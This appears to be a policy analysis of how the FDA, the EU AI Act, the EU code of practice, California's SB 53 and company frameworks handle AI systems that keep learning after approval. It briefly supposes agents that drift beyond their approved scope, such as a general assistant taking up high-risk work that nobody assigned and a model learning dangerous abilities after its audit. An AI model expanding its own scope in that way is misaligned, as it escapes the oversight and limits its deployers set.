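In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise many medical devices, including software, before anyone may sell them. In 2020 its policy still required "locked" algorithms that could not change after approval, as Feng wrote at the time. In December 2022, Congress allowed manufacturers to change a device without a new application if the change follows a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has authorised.

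Without such a plan, a manufacturer generally has to apply again before making a major change to a device's intended use, or a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The threshold is lower for devices that go through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route, where any change affecting safety or effectiveness generally requires another application.

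The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), is not legally binding. It recommends a plan in three parts, and the December 2024 edition explains in detail what each part should contain.

In the first part, the manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes that it can test. It states how often it expects to make them, whether software will make them automatically or a person will be involved, and whether every device will change in the same way or each will adapt to its own hospital or patients. For example, a plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain a model every month on new scans from the same type of scanner.

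The second part is a protocol for making and testing each change. It covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, measure its performance, release the update and inform users. The manufacturer must set the pass mark before it knows the results. The test data must not be used in training, and should generally come from different sites.

The third part is an impact assessment, which sets out the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

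A significant change still needs a new submission if the plan doesn't list it. A listed change usually needs one too if the manufacturer doesn't follow the protocol, for instance by releasing an update that missed its pass mark. The manufacturer can abandon a failed update and keep the old version. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, the FDA may take legal action, including seizing the device. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the current edition of the guidance includes a flowchart for these decisions.

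Every planned change has to keep the device within its intended use. The manufacturer generally can't widen the plan without a new submission, even if its earlier updates have performed well. In this respect, the plan works like Zhang and Zhang's fixed authority ceiling.

The FDA's rules also offer some protection against bio-creep across successive products. Manufacturers bring many devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare its new device with the version the FDA authorised before those changes. This prevents an update the FDA hasn't reviewed from becoming the standard for later devices.

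The protection is incomplete because the changed device can become a standard once the FDA clears it in a later submission, and the agency doesn't intend to re-examine then whether each change made under the plan was adequate. Losses can also add up within a single plan unless it includes a fixed minimum or one of Feng and colleagues' stricter approval policies.

### Whether a plan can permit continuous learning

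The 2024 edition explicitly covers devices that update themselves automatically, and allows updates at any pace from yearly to continuous. A single planned change, such as retraining on new data of the same kind, could in principle cover every update to a device that learns every five hours. A plan saves the manufacturer paperwork, but each update would still have to pass the protocol's tests.

The FDA says only that it "will consider" plans for automatic changes and calls this an evolving area. It suggests that manufacturers define limits on what automatic updates can do and discuss them with the agency before applying. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised change control plans through all three of its main approval routes. It is unclear how many plans are in use, or whether any of them lets a device learn continuously without a person approving each update.

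### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. These include AI in some products that already need outside safety checks, such as certain medical devices, and AI for listed purposes in areas such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. Writing software isn't on the list, so the coding agent would normally fall outside these requirements. Suppose instead that a company sells a recruiting agent that ranks job applicants and learns every five hours from employers' decisions about whom to interview.

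The company, which the Act calls the provider, must first complete a conformity assessment to show that the agent meets the requirements, including those on accuracy, human oversight and risk management. It needs a new assessment after any "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or changes its intended purpose (Schnurr, 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*).

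Article 43(4) makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if they are "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment" and appear in the technical documentation. Recital 128, which explains the rule's purpose, describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

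The recruiting agent's provider could therefore describe how the agent will learn, the lowest accuracy allowed, and how far its error rates may differ between groups of applicants. While the agent stays within those limits, its 33rd update needs no more paperwork than its first. Schnurr reads the exception the same way, because a change outside the limits could create risks that nobody had assessed.

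The rule depends heavily on how the provider writes those limits. Schnurr points out that a provider can define the scope of its first assessment broadly or narrowly. It might write only that the agent will learn from feedback, and then claim to have foreseen every later change. This shouldn't be enough, because the exception requires the provider to determine in advance the changes in performance as well as the method of learning. But for recruitment and most other listed purposes, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so a regulator may not see a vague description until something has gone wrong.

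### Routine and substantial updates

The definition covers changes to the whole AI system, including the harness as well as the weights. Schnurr lists new tools, new data sources, revised system prompts, weaker filters and different arrangements for human oversight among the changes that could matter. Memories that change the recruiting agent's rankings probably count as learning and can fall under the exception. A new tool that lets the agent search applicants' social media would need a new assessment if the provider hadn't planned for it and it affected compliance.

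Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to choose existing staff for promotion, adds their attendance records, and has it analyse videos of candidates. These changes are probably substantial if the first assessment didn't anticipate them. Other cases are much less clear:

- The retailer retrains the system on the last twelve months of applications, which slightly changes its accuracy for different groups.
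- The retailer adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one.

The second case involves no new code or training data, but it could affect applicants more than the first.

An update can also stay within its own limits and still make another system less safe. In Schnurr's hospital example, one system predicts each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that prediction to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's vendor recalibrates it under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The same score now means something different from what it meant when the second system was tested, so the second system may miss patients who are getting worse, even though nobody has changed it. The Act doesn't make clear whether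 there has been a substantial modification, where it happened, or which vendor is responsible.

A new assessment doesn't always require repeating every test. The Act's concept of substantial modification draws on the EU's general guide to product rules, which lets a manufacturer reuse tests of anything the change doesn't affect. Reusing tests is sensible for a machine with separate parts, but riskier for a language model, given the side effects that Usama and Qadir measured.

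Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, though he says they should weigh this against the extra work for providers. For a system updated every five hours, this check would be much more useful than judging any single update. His suggestion is notable because his paper generally favours leaving routine updates outside the rule, and it belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft.

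The law is also hard to apply when a provider tests an update on real users, as Cursor did with Composer. The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Schnurr finds it unclear whether trying an update on real users is still research or already deployment of a modified system. The recruiting agent's provider would face this question if it tried an update on some of its customers' applicants.

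### Feedback loops

For high-risk systems that continue to learn, Article 15(4) also requires the provider to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs. The provider must take suitable measures against any such feedback loops that remain.

Employers mostly interview the applicants the recruiting agent ranks highly, and the agent learns from those interviews. If it wrongly ranks older applicants low, few of them get interviews, and the agent treats this as further evidence that they are poor candidates. Feng notes that feedback loops like this can make an initially fair algorithm increasingly unfair. The provider could break the loop by having employers interview a few randomly chosen applicants and using the results to correct the rankings.

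This duty applies even to changes the provider planned, so a provider can't satisfy it just by describing the loop in its first assessment. But the duty concerns biased outputs, so it would not obviously apply to an agent that becomes less cautious by learning from harmless tasks.

### Application dates and guidelines

None of these high-risk rules applies yet. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026 postponed them (its changes are marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with listed purposes, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. According to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, these dates are respectively sixteen and twelve months later than the original ones.

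Those draft guidelines, which the European Commission published in May 2026, cover which systems are high-risk but not which changes are substantial. Schnurr wrote in June that guidelines on substantial modification were still to come, and none appear to have followed by early December. He recommends that the coming guidelines list changes that do and don't qualify, as existing EU guidance on medical software does.

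### Rules for frontier models

A general-purpose language model has no conformity assessment for a particular use, so it has no approved baseline for comparison. The EU instead requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious, large-scale risks. They can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply.

A developer that follows the code's safety chapter writes a report explaining why its model's risks are acceptable. It has to update the report if it has reason to believe this explanation has been "materially undermined", for example because of further training, access to new tools or a serious incident. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it also has to update the report at least every six months, with exceptions, such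 as when a model hasn't changed.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't set a threshold for what counts as substantial, but it requires the largest developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide.

Companies' own frameworks have used similar triggers. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for reassessment if a change in how the company deployed a model meant earlier safety reports no longer reasonably applied. It also covered small updates that turned out to increase a model's capabilities significantly. These triggers are close to Shajari's test of whether evidence still applies, but they rely on the company noticing the change.

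The October 2024 edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, had a more mechanical trigger. It required a full assessment if a model had become notably more capable, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated since the last assessment. The second condition didn't require anyone to judge whether a particular update mattered, but at the coding agent's pace, about 880 updates would accumulate before it applied.

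### Rules built around discrete releases

In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Lawfare, December 2025), the legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues that continual learning could undermine much of this, because many rules treat a model as a finished product. Both SB 53 and parts of the AI Act select models by the computing power used to train them, as a rough measure of what they can do. That measure becomes less reliable if models gain abilities through use. And if each user's copy learns separately, there will be at least as many models as users.

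An audit before release can also miss what a model learns later. A model might be unable to help with a biological weapon when auditors test it, then learn to do so in a university laboratory where nobody intends any harm. Some scholars want to regulate the companies that develop AI instead of individual models, but Wilf-Townsend thinks this would also work less well if models change in important ways after they leave the developer.

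He presents this as speculation about a technology that may never arrive or may prove harmless, and he leaves aside agents that develop autonomy. His argument is persuasive about thresholds based on training compute, since a saved memory can make an agent less safe without using any. It is weaker against rules that already provide for change, as a comparison of the main ones shows.

| Rule | An update every five hours | New memories or tools | Who judges whether a change matters |
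|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Allowed if the plan covers it and it passes the tests | Covered if they could significantly affect safety | The FDA for planned changes; the manufacturer first for others |
| AI Act, Article 43(4) | Exempt within limits set in advance | Covered as part of the system | Usually the provider, whom regulators can overrule |
| EU code of practice | New assessment if the old justification no longer holds | New tools are a named example | The developer, under EU supervision |
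| California's SB 53 | New report only if the model is "substantially modified" | Unclear, because the law concerns models | The developer, by its own published criteria |

Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators might eventually control how developers allow their models to change. The FDA's plans and Article 43(4) already do this, and neither depends on identifying a new release. The FDA also asks manufacturers to explain how devices will adapt to local conditions, which addresses part of his concern about separate copies. These rules work best for products with a narrow purpose, because the manufacturer of a scan reader can list in advance how it may change. A developer could hardly do that for a coding agent that writes its own notes and tools.

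The rules for general-purpose models suit such an agent better because they don't require a list, but they rely on the developer's judgement. A developer under SB 53 could compare each version with the one before and conclude that none of a year's 1,752 updates was substantial. The code of practice is stricter on this point because its test is whether the last report's justification still holds, so small changes should count once they add up.

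### Responsibility for what an agent learns from its users

Wilf-Townsend is also concerned about liability. In his example, a developer prevents its model from discriminating by race, and a software company retrains it for the insurance industry. An insurance agent then uses it in a way that unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The insurance agent may have little idea how to prevent this, and the developer, which has the expertise, no longer controls what the model learns.

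Under the AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The same applies to anyone who turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one by changing its intended purpose. If the software company sold its tool for a listed insurance purpose, it would be the provider. The original developer would have to supply information and technical help, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use. The Act doesn't make clear whether the insurance agent, who only used the product, counts as having made a modification that the product learned by itself. These rules also don't determine who has to compensate the victims.

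An agent might even take up a high-risk purpose that nobody chose. Schnurr describes a general assistant with access to all of an organisation's systems that could start doing work that counts as high-risk. He considers the Act's rule on changes of purpose poorly suited to this case, because it depends on identifying someone who changed the purpose. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines extend the high-risk category to agents that coordinate linked actions serving a high-risk purpose. That would help to classify the assistant, but not to decide who is responsible for it. An employer can reduce the risk by keeping applicants' files and personnel records outside the assistant's authority ceiling.
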